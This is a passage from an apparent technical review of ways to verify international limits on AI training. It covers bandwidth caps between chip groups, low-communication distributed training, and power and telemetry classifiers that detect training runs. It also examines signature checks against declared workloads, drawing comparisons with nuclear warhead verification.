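Scher and Thiergart do not rely on that whole gap, because developers can train with much less communication. Each group can train alone for many iterations before sharing what it has learned, and it can compress what it sends. Scher and Thiergart allow for a hundredfold reduction from each method, or 10,000-fold in all, which lowers the training traffic to 13.1 MB/s. They set the limit about a hundred times lower, at 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s), so that even a run using both methods would take about a hundred times as long.

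Harack and colleagues cite this calculation when they say that the bandwidth between groups would need to be "surprisingly low". The limit is designed to impose the hundredfold penalty, but nobody has measured it. Scher and Thiergart call their allowance for efficient training rough and a large source of error. They multiply two savings, one of which comes from fine-tuning experiments, without a test of both together at this scale.

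The limit must also fall within a narrow range, because lawful inference already needs 85 KB/s and a limit much above 131 KB/s would not slow economical training a hundredfold. The rack in Lucid Computing's estimate would need 400 KB/s for its output alone, so a limit based on 2024 hardware would restrict lawful work on newer chips.

The following table shows how three limits affect the 70-billion-parameter model on 16,000 chips. The chips are assumed to keep computing while data travel, so the slower of the two activities determines the overall speed.

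| Limit per group | Text that fits, at 4 bytes per token | Time for one full exchange | Slowdown of ordinary training | Slowdown with 10,000 times less communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s (0.125 MB/s) | 31,000 tokens per second | 13 days | About 1,000,000-fold | About 100-fold |
| 8 Mb/s (1 MB/s) | 250,000 tokens per second | 39 hours | About 130,000-fold | About 13-fold |
| 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | 31 million tokens per second | 19 minutes | About 1,000-fold | None |

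A prover could also divide the model itself, giving each group some of the layers and passing intermediate results from one group to the next. Pipeline parallelism, as this is called, avoids exchanging gradients for the whole model, but the intermediate results are still much bulkier than text. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token as 16,384 numbers between layers. Scher and Thiergart consider a model designed to keep this traffic small, with 5,000 numbers per token, and find that a 1 Mb/s link would pass 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression improved this a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's. They warn that designs with sparser intermediate results could narrow the gap.

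### Measurements on a small cluster

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in 2026 on two machines, each with two A100 chips, an older Nvidia model. Training produced an average of about 1 GB of traffic per second between the machines in one comparison, and 2 to 3 GB in others. Inference produced about 10 KB per second, apart from a spike while the model loaded. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would prevent the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

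They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, the best-known method of training with little communication, with the machines sharing results only once every 500 iterations. Total traffic fell from more than 10,000 GB to about 100 GB. Transferring even this reduced amount would take about 28 hours at 1 MB/s, whereas the original traffic would take an hour or two at the speeds they measured. They judge that the limit withstands this basic attempt at evasion. A test with four chips and a small model is enough to confirm that training and inference differ greatly in their traffic, but it is weaker evidence about what a state could do with thousands of chips and several years to improve its methods.

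### Training with little communication

Training runs over the public internet are a harder test for the limit. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. The participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and shared them once every 30 iterations. Their connections ran at up to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, yet their chips spent about 94.5 per cent of the time computing. On standard tests, the model was broadly competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer chips.

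Runs of this size already work at 1 Gb/s and even 100 Mb/s, so a limit at either speed cannot be relied on to prevent this kind of training. But neither run is evidence about links of 1 Mb/s, which is less than a hundredth of the upload speed in the Covenant run. The savings in the Covenant run multiply to about 4,400-fold, which is within the 10,000-fold allowance that Scher and Thiergart made in 2024. In simulations from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the cost of such training rises steeply as bandwidth falls from 1 Gb/s to 10 Mb/s.

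It is also uncertain how well low-communication training scales. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly an eightieth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. A 2025 review, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, described it as unclear whether low-communication methods could match the largest conventional runs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) has since reported results comparable to those of standard training across several model sizes, even when hardware kept failing.

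Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and text completely, but they expect the limits will have to change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic and predicts that fixed sets may quickly lose their effect as distributed training improves. On present evidence, a limit near 1 Mb/s would probably still make the largest training runs much slower. Each further saving in communication would reduce that slowdown in proportion, and the verifier could not lower the limit much further to compensate without interrupting lawful inference.

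Scher and Thiergart also warn that the limit may hardly slow training if most of the computing goes into generating synthetic data, because the link can carry synthetic text as easily as a chatbot's answers. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem.

### What the verifier learns and what lawful users pay

The verifier learns how many chips there are, how they connect and where they are, but almost nothing about what they compute. A limiter that only blocks excess traffic does not have to report how much went through. Taps can provide stronger evidence by recording traffic so that a verifier can later repeat part of the computation, but both sides must trust the facility that repeats it. Lucid Computing recommends bandwidth limits as a stage governments could reach sooner.

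The limit applies to every large job, whether or not the agreement forbids it. A developer with permission to train a big model would have to do it elsewhere or have the groups reconnected. A scientific simulation that exchanges a lot of data between thousands of chips would also slow down.

Some kinds of inference also need more bandwidth than text does. In the tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, generating one image every two seconds produced about 700 KB/s, which is under their 1 MB/s limit but more than five times the limit that Scher and Thiergart propose. Their test cluster had only four chips, and at the same rate per chip, a group of 128 would need about 22 MB/s. Short videos produced less traffic than images because each took much longer to compute. Long prompts are a smaller problem, but a document of a million tokens is about 4 MB and would occupy a 1 Mb/s link for half a minute. Scher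 and Thiergart suggest keeping many groups for text only and supervising the rest more closely.

Lucid Computing instead sets its limit at 1 Gb/s per group, which leaves room for image-heavy work. As the table shows, this would not slow economical training of a 70-billion-parameter model. The company wants to stop anyone from training a model about ten times the size of today's largest. A single group would not have enough memory to hold such a model during training, so several groups would have to share each copy and communicate constantly. A router that assigns requests to groups at random would make this harder still. The company estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as much chip time. That figure comes from the same AI-generated appendix, and when the brief appeared nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it. Another drawback is that a model could search the web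 or run code only through software outside the group.

No version of the limit prevents training inside a single group. At the rate assumed for the compute cap, 128 H100s could train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about 11 days. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take them nearly four years, but a group of 1,024 chips could do it in about six months. Whether this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that owners of small clusters with little outside bandwidth might be exempt from closer checks. A stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, so it would still cover a group of 128.

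The right threshold will change as models, chips and training methods do. A limit built into the chips would be difficult to adjust without replacing them. Network equipment is easier to change, but Scher and Thiergart point out that this also makes it easier for a government to leave the agreement and reconnect its chips. They think an agreement that has to last for decades would need something more permanent.

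### Chip density controls

A treaty could also restrict how many chips an operator may keep in one area, so that a large run would have to span distant sites. Harack and colleagues see political obstacles to such chip density controls. Companies cluster data centres in places such as Northern Virginia, where power and internet connections are readily available. Checking density in such a crowded region requires knowing exactly where the chips are, and armed forces are unlikely to reveal the locations of theirs. As distributed training improves, distance alone may also not prevent a large run. A verifier might instead prefer chips to be concentrated in a few large data centres, because each additional site adds to the cost of monitoring.

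## Recognising training from power and telemetry

A bandwidth limit also slows lawful work, and a prover may refuse to rewire its cluster. The verifier could instead leave the wiring alone and try to recognise training when it happens. Most attempts rely on a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. Its makers fit it to labelled examples, which are recordings of chips whose work they know, and then apply it to chips whose work they do not know. The usual categories are training, inference and work unrelated to AI. (The signature check, which compares a signal with recordings of the declared work, needs no examples of training.)

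### From a recording to a label

Gargiulo and Kulp carry out the whole procedure on a single chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses the magnetic field of a current, around the power cables of an H200. The measurement therefore does not depend on the chip's software. The coil detects fluctuations in the current but not its steady level.

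Each window of the recorded signal lasts five seconds and contains about 50 million readings, taken at nearly 10 million a second. A window has to be long enough to capture the pattern of interest, and every training recording in the study contains at least one complete optimizer update.

They then summarised each window with 30 numbers, called features. Twenty-two describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations, such as the share in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight describe how the signal changes over time, such as how regularly a pattern repeats and for what fraction of the window the chip was quiet. None depends on the signal's overall size, so a model does not count as training merely because it draws more power.

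The classifier is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether more than half of the signal lies below a certain frequency. The fitting procedure gives each tree a different random sample of the labelled examples and selects the tests that best separate them by label. The forest's output is the class that the most trees predict. Gargiulo and Kulp use one forest to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference.

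The 17 language models have between 4 and 21 billion parameters. Each has ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. The 25 non-AI programs, one of which is an idle chip, supply another 250 recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, fitted the forests to four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. If recordings of the same model had been in both the fitting and test data, the forests could have scored well by recognising the model instead of the training.

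The 97 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier needs some context, because 510 of the 930 recordings are of training, and a program that always answered "training" would be right 55 per cent of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.955. For each category, F1 combines precision (how many of the recordings with that label deserve it) and recall (how many of the recordings that deserve the label get it):

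F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The macro average is the plain mean over the three categories. The program that always answered "training" would score about 0.24.

### Why training shows

Training includes a backward pass and an optimizer update, which inference lacks, and the update is the easiest part of training to spot. During the forward and backward passes, the chip performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory, so its power draw stays high and fairly even. During the update, it fetches every weight and its gradient but does little arithmetic on each, so it probably spends most of that time waiting for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update usually appears as a short, deep dip in the current.

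Recognising this pattern does not require a very fast sensor. Almost all of the signal lies below 20,000 Hz, and the phases of training differ most below 200 Hz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, the forests still labelled about 95 per cent of the recordings correctly. A slower sensor may also expose less of the prover's other secrets.

Training on a cluster produces a second pattern in power draw, because the chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of real jobs on up to 64 H100s, ten times a second. When they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model, the alternation appeared at every cluster size, and the variation in total power rose in proportion to the number of machines. This is what one would expect if the chips' power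 draw rises and falls together. Independent loads partly cancel, so their combined variation grows only with the square root of their number. Scher and Thiergart note that the swings reached tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

Training jobs also contain stretches of inference. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 chips, the total power draw swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, largely because training paused at intervals to generate test images. A window within one of these stretches contains no backward pass or weight update, so a verifier who examines only a few windows could mislabel the job.

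Averages don't reliably show what type of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte fetched from memory. In 101 of them, the figure fell within the range for training. Prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, matched training almost exactly in some settings. The features therefore have to describe how the signal changes over time.

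Rahman and Tajdari also argue that energy use is very hard to hide. Training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass. However, a power meter does not measure the number of tokens, and inference on three times as many tokens uses about as much energy as training. The argument therefore mainly helps a verifier who knows how many tokens the chip processed.

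### Records that cloud companies already keep

In 2024, before these measurements, Heim and colleagues proposed using such classifiers for regulation at cloud companies. Their proposal drew partly on interviews with six cloud companies about the records they keep.

Billing records show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the cloud company supplies the chips. Cloud companies also monitor power draw and the traffic between servers to keep their machines healthy, and some record how heavily each chip uses its cores and memory. Customers could change these readings by changing how their programs run, though this would probably reduce performance.

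Billing records alone are enough to classify workloads crudely. A customer who rents tens of thousands of closely linked chips is much more likely than others to be training a large model. Heim and colleagues suggest that companies ask such customers to declare their work, check the declarations with an automatic classifier and look more closely wherever the classifier's result is uncertain.

The best evidence they could cite was a classifier, based on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubted that such results would carry over to a working data centre, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standardised software and on few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high when each false positive could mean reporting an innocent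 customer to a regulator.

### Counters inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to on-chip telemetry, the readings a chip takes of its own operation. They used nine counters available on Nvidia chips, which cover power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip is and how much data it exchanges with the host computer. Reading them once a second does not noticeably slow the chip.

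The collection has 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Some runs used up to eight chips at once. Rahman and Tajdari computed 166 features for each window, mostly averages, spreads and extremes of each counter, plus measures of how the readings repeat. With 30-second windows, a random forest correctly identified whether a chip was training in 98.2 per cent of cases. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

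A false-positive rate of 3.1 per cent would produce many false alarms for an operator whose 4,000 chips all serve a chatbot. Each chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day, so the verifier could expect about 89 false alarms per chip and 357,000 for the building every day. Some kinds of lawful work would probably cause false alarms constantly and others hardly ever. However the errors are spread, a verifier would have to combine many windows before acting.

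### A meter for the whole site

A meter on a site's supply line is easier to install than a sensor on every chip, but it measures only the site's total power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulate a site where one large job takes nine-tenths of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The verifier must decide whether the large job is training or inference.

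Kimpson, Baker and Graham's main detector looks for a pattern specified in advance, rather than using a classifier fitted to examples of training. The pattern is the regular cycle of computing and communicating, which in their model repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. An overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours, so they use a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a weak signal as its frequency drifts.

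The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

score = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps along the path) ÷ number of frames

Here L is the natural logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency divided by the median power in that frame. Each step between neighbouring frequencies, which are one-sixteenth of a cycle per second apart, subtracts one point from the score. A training cycle scores high because it stays strong while its frequency changes slowly. Ordinary inference produces power fluctuations at many frequencies, so no smooth path stays strong for long. The alarm threshold is the score that only 1 per cent of windows exceed when the large job is inference.

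With this threshold, the detector caught every simulated run whose cycle drifted moderately and 96 per cent of those with the largest drift. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady cycle but only 23 per cent of those whose cycle drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to about a third when the meter took one reading a second, and also when it averaged over one second. If a cycle takes one second, each one-second average covers a full cycle, so the readings come out almost the same. The cycle doesn't show at all in hourly figures. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training at that resolution as a large, steady industrial load, while inference demand follows users' daily and weekly patterns. However, a company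 that runs inference jobs in bulk around the clock might also have steady demand.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window means about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham reduce the number by adding up evidence from successive windows and raising an alarm only when the total is strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days on which the large job was inference, the combined test raised three false alarms.

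These rates are predictions from a model. The training part of the model is based on published measurements of real data centres, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham had to devise the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real traces. If real inference is more regular than they assume, there will be more false alarms. Data centres may also install equipment that smooths their load to protect the grid, and a verifier might then need a meter closer to the chips.

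One of the study's five look-alike loads performs complete training steps but discards every update. Its power trace is the same as that of real training, so no meter or classifier could tell them apart. Few operators would have a reason to run such a job. False alarms from lawful inference are a more practical worry. Servers that only run prefill, or that run a model over a large batch of test questions, may draw power in a similar cycle and set off the detector.

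### Who controls the sensor

| Sensor | Readings per second | Who controls the readings | Access the verifier needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | The prover, unless the hardware protects them | A secure data connection | Up to 8 chips at once |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | About 10 million | The verifier | The power cables of each chip | One chip |
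| Site power meter (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) | 2 or more | The verifier | The site's supply line | Simulated data |

On-chip counters provide the richest data, but the verifier receives their readings through software that the prover runs, so the prover could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the prover reports them accurately. They list three safeguards a real system would need: a protected path for reading the counters, a signature from a key stored in the hardware, and a check at start-up that nobody has altered the monitoring program.

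The problem is smaller when the prover is a cloud customer, because the cloud company usually controls the host computer and can read the counters itself. But some customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they run all the software themselves, and Heim and colleagues note that chip-level readings are hard to collect from these machines.

Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall during 49 runs on one desktop computer. In ordinary runs, each one-watt rise in the chip's reading came with a 0.97-watt rise at the wall. The chip's readings are therefore reasonably accurate when nobody interferes with them, and a second meter could help expose false ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what a verifier could do without trusting either the chip or its host. It measures how the timing of computations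 and memory accesses shifts as the chip becomes busier, which roughly indicates how heavily it is being used.

A verifier's own probe doesn't rely on the prover's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need physical access, tamper protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring. With one probe per chip, the chatbot's operator would have to let inspectors install 4,000. The probe also doesn't measure current that reaches the chip through its server slot rather than the cable. A site meter needs far less access, but the prover owns all the equipment behind it.

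Even with a trustworthy sensor, the prover can make training harder to detect by changing how its programs run. In the hardest tests of disguised training, the two chip-level classifiers caught between 43 and 88 per cent of it. The site detector caught as little as 27 per cent of five-minute windows, but at least 87 per cent of runs over a whole day. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest rates to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule based only on the dip at the optimizer update.

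### Lawful work that looks like training

A classifier gives every recording one of its labels, even if the recording resembles none of the examples it was fitted to. Its accuracy on new chips and new AI models depends on how varied those examples were. Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight chip models at a time and tested it on the ninth, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate each time. When they fitted it to a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent.

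*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives another encouraging result. A detector fitted only to the training of Llama models classed the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, as similar. It placed inference and the training of an image classifier further away, and BERT, an older kind of language model, near the boundary.

New kinds of lawful work are a harder test. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) followed Gargiulo and Kulp's design to fit two forest classifiers to their recordings, then applied both classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The first, which had learned from ordinary training, inference and non-AI work, labelled 2.4 per cent of the declared prefill as training. The second, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, labelled all of the declared prefill as training.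 Neither classifier made any mistakes on decode.

Before applying the forests to the new recordings, Kimpson required that they flag at least 80 per cent of honest training and no more than 20 per cent of declared work. Both forests passed. The second flagged only 16.7 per cent of declared work overall because decode recordings outnumbered prefill recordings five to one. Some services run prefill on its own pool of servers, which the second forest would flag constantly, so a verifier should ask for a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of declared work.

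The failure may have more than one cause. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of inference resemble prefill, so the second forest's training data included work of this general type. But Kimpson's model has 168 million parameters, far fewer than any of theirs, and his equipment filters the signal differently. When he applied his version of the method to their original recordings, it reached 91 per cent accuracy instead of 97. Part of the error may therefore come from the measurement. A verifier could face the same problem, because equipment in the field may also differ from the laboratory's.

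Adding the missing kinds of work to the examples reduces false alarms. When Kimpson fitted a classifier to a wider set that included prefill, it flagged 4 per cent of those same prefill recordings. But a verifier has to record the prover's lawful work to get such examples, which removes one advantage of fitting the classifier elsewhere. The examples also go out of date. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that the signals would change with each new generation of algorithms and chips, so somebody would have to keep refitting the classifier.

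### What remains untested

None of these studies has tested a detector on a real frontier cluster. The largest measured jobs ran on 64 chips, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power those jobs used but did not try to classify it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to compare their simulations with real training on many chips, but say they do not yet have the hardware. None of the studies tried to cover several chips with one probe, which would make probes much more practical.

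All the chips in the measured tests came from Nvidia. Rahman and Tajdari point out that companies also use large numbers of chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon. An agreement that included China would probably have to cover Huawei's chips, and nobody knows whether a classifier fitted to Nvidia's would work on them.

The lawful work in the tests was also simpler than that of a real service. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decode, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test a system that serves many users at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham mention sites that have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones. A detector would find training there but would not show whether it was the permitted kind. The studies also tested a limited set of disguises, whereas Scher and Thiergart consider a state with the resources to write its own software to disguise training.

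None of the studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so it is unknown how a classifier would label a run that consists mostly of generating practice attempts.

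## Checking that signals match the declared work

A classifier trained on labelled examples can fail on any kind of work those examples leave out, such as a new lawful service or an unanticipated disguise. Scher and Thiergart propose a check that needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record signals such as power draw or network traffic while the operator runs a job that the agreement permits. Later they monitor the same signals and investigate if the readings differ from the recording. This check would flag a chip that mines cryptocurrency when its operator declared a chatbot, whereas a test for training would not.

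Signature checks should also be harder to cheat than classifiers. A training run can get past a classifier in many ways, since it only has to look unlike training, but it has to look like a particular job on particular machines to pass a signature check. The signature also comes from the chips that the verifier will monitor, which avoids the difficulty classifiers have with unfamiliar hardware.

Scher and Thiergart rated the idea as highly feasible in 2024 and estimated that it would take less than two years to develop. The evidence at the time came from studies that did not test an operator who was trying to hide work. In *Catch Me If You Can*, for example, Copos and Peisert (2020) identified programs on high-performance computers from the electric current the machines drew, and others had similar success.

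### Brief access to the code

While inspectors record the signals that make up a permitted job's signature, they need to see the code to confirm that the chips are running that job. They need to see it again only when the operator introduces a new kind of work or the signals change. Harmless prompts are enough for the recording, since a prompt's subject should hardly affect the signature. With standing access, inspectors could see everything the chips process for as long as the agreement lasts, including the armed forces' prompts.

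Even brief access could expose valuable secrets to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a while with restricted communication with their home country. If AI is developing quickly, what they have seen may be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

The number of visits depends on how often the work changes and how finely the agreement defines a workload. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a compressed version of Llama 3 70B answering requests on 128 H100s, and they do not know whether the same model on 16 chips would need its own recording. They expect a few popular models to account for much of the world's inference, so a fairly short list of signatures might cover most chips. But a company that replaced its main model every two months would need at least six visits a year.

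Baker and colleagues propose a variant in which the verifier records permitted work on its own hardware, so it does not have to worry about what else the prover's chips were doing during the recording. However, the signatures then have to carry over to the prover's chips, one of the difficulties that recording on those chips was meant to avoid.

### Building the check

In November 2026, Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of a signature check that uses measurements from outside the chip. He used the same H200 and 168-million-parameter model as in his classifier tests, and the declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. He also recorded ordinary training, programs unrelated to AI, and training disguised in five ways, which included alternating it with inference and running the two at the same time.

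The 62 runs produced 23.4 hours of recordings of the chip's supply current. Earlier studies had mostly used short recordings of a single job, but a cheating operator might start and stop training in the middle of lawful work. Long recordings let Kimpson test the check as a continuous monitor. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and summarise each with 25 features, much like those that the current-probe classifier uses.
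2. Fit a one-class model to windows of declared work. Such a model learns what one category looks like and scores new windows by how much they differ from it.
3. Score separate recordings of declared work from another day, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.
4. Score a new window every second, with each window overlapping the last, and flag any that exceeds the threshold.
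5. Start an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and end it after five in a row do not.

The one-class model is an isolation forest with 500 trees. Each tree picks a feature at random and splits the windows at a random value of that feature, then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to separate from them, while an unusual one takes only a few. The score is:

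score = 2^(−a ÷ b)

Here *a* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window, and *b* is the expected number for a group of that size. A window that takes the expected number scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the number of splits falls towards zero. With the software's default settings, *b* is about 10, so the threshold in Kimpson's main test, 0.629, corresponds to about seven splits.

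Kimpson set that threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 340 windows, half from decode and half from idle time, so about 17 of them score above it. The verifier therefore expects about one window in 20 of similar work to exceed the threshold, and relies on the three-of-five rule to ignore isolated cases.

### Results on the test day

The check flagged every window in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9 per cent of the windows for each of the other disguises. In recordings from a separate day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training among declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. He excluded four that ran past the end of a recording, and the monitor detected the other 188.

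Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The delay can be shorter than a window because the windows overlap, so the monitor may flag a window that contains only a second or two of training. In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began, probably because the previous episode had just ended.

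The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, were declared serving, all of it decode. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, but a short quiet period can't rule out a fairly high alarm rate. If alarms occur independently, the 95 per cent upper limit after *T* hours without one is about 3 ÷ *T* per hour:

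3 ÷ 0.475 = 6.3 alarms per hour

The result is therefore compatible with up to about 150 false alarms a day from one busy chip. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take days of serving.

Detection did not depend on the exact settings. Kimpson tried thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and alarm rules ranging from two of three windows to all five of five. The monitor caught all 188 episodes at every setting, with at most two false alarms during serving and four during idle time.

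The gap between permitted and other work is narrow, however. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. In the hidden run that most resembled declared work, the lowest score was 0.658. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on only two recordings. When Kimpson resampled them, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, which at the upper end is only 0.017 below that run's lowest score. A classifier fitted to labelled data from the same chip detected training nearly as well, but it needed examples of training to learn from.

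### Loud and silent failures

The reference is the set of recordings that defines the declared work. One part trains the forest, and the other sets the threshold. Leaving recordings out of one part can have the opposite effect to leaving them out of the other.

An operator might honestly declare decode, prefill and idle time, while the inspectors record only decode and use it for both parts. The forest was not trained on data from idle chips, so idle windows score above the threshold. In Kimpson's test of this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. He calls this a loud failure: the monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

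Suppose the inspectors leave idle time out of the fit but include it when they set the threshold. Idle windows make up half of the threshold recordings, and they score very high because the forest was not fitted on any. The 95th percentile therefore falls among the idle scores, which raises the threshold to 0.786. Hidden training scores lower than an idle chip, so it stays below the threshold. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Its output on declared work looks like that of a working monitor, so it would not alert the inspectors to the failure.

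| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Declared work on the test day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | No alarms |

Prefill was missing from the fit too, and the raised threshold hid that omission as well. With a threshold based on decode alone, the check flagged every prefill window. With the raised threshold it flagged none, so the verifier got no warning that the reference was incomplete.

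Recordings contaminated with undeclared work can also make the check fail silently, because it then treats that work as normal.

A verifier therefore needs a positive control, a run of known training work that the monitor should flag, because an absence of alarms isn't evidence that the monitor works. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, whereas the silent one flagged 0.17 per cent. So the signature check needs examples of forbidden work for testing, even though it needs none to build. An agreement would have to permit these short training runs, because they would otherwise violate it.

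Training that runs alone on the chip is too easy to detect to be a good control. A threshold that catches it can still miss training mixed with inference, which looks more like the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training the verifier is worried about would.

### Making a reference the verifier can trust

Kimpson made the reference recordings himself and knew what the chip was running. A real verifier would have to make them on hardware whose software the prover controls, so inspectors would need to witness each recording and rule out any other work on the chip. Reading the code helps only if the chip runs that code.

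Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes the template approach, in which inspectors compare the radiation from a sealed container with a recording from a reference warhead of the same type. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) notes that a system from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, uses only 16 numbers for a template. The system grew out of equipment used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium parts at the Pantex weapons plant.

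The other main approach checks for general attributes, such as the presence of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The signature check is like a template, while a classifier that looks for general features of training is closer to an attribute test. According to Yan and Glaser, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to inspecting many items of the same type, which is encouraging for a data centre where thousands of chips serve one model. But during the 1990s most research moved from templates to attributes, partly because the United States and Russia had not settled how to protect the sensitive information in templates.

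Yan and Glaser consider confirming that the reference item is authentic the most fundamental challenge. If a state supplies a fake warhead as the reference, later fakes will match it. Inspectors could instead pick the reference at random from warheads deployed on missiles, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to record signals from randomly chosen chips while they serve real customers. This would be weaker evidence, because a chip can answer customers and train a model at the same time. An operator may also update its software every few weeks, whereas a warhead stays much the same for years.

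The recordings should also span several days. In an exploratory test, Kimpson built small references from ten windows of decode, spread over about four minutes of a single run. On average, these references flagged 29 per cent of the same workload on other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the run they came from. They were much shorter than the main reference and used a different rule for flagging, so the 29 per cent does not estimate the full check's error rate. The result does suggest that inspectors would need to visit more than once.

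The main reference, which covered several days, was more stable and flagged only 0.6 per cent of decode on the test day. Across all five decode runs, it flagged 5 of 850 windows, the first in each run, although three of those runs were part of the reference.

Results for idle time were less consistent. The check flagged 9 per cent of the idle windows that Kimpson used to set the threshold, but only 0.1 per cent of those from the day before. This may be because his recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to measure properly, which can appear in the data as false low-frequency signals. When the chip was idle and drew little current, the false signals could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. A filter might make the threshold more reliable, but he did not test one.

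Finally, the verifier should hold back some recordings of each declared workload and run the check on them. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged all the prefill. When he included it, the check flagged 1 of 170 windows, though he had used those same windows to fit the forest. One model can therefore cover several kinds of work, provided the inspectors have recorded them all.

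### Larger models and longer declarations

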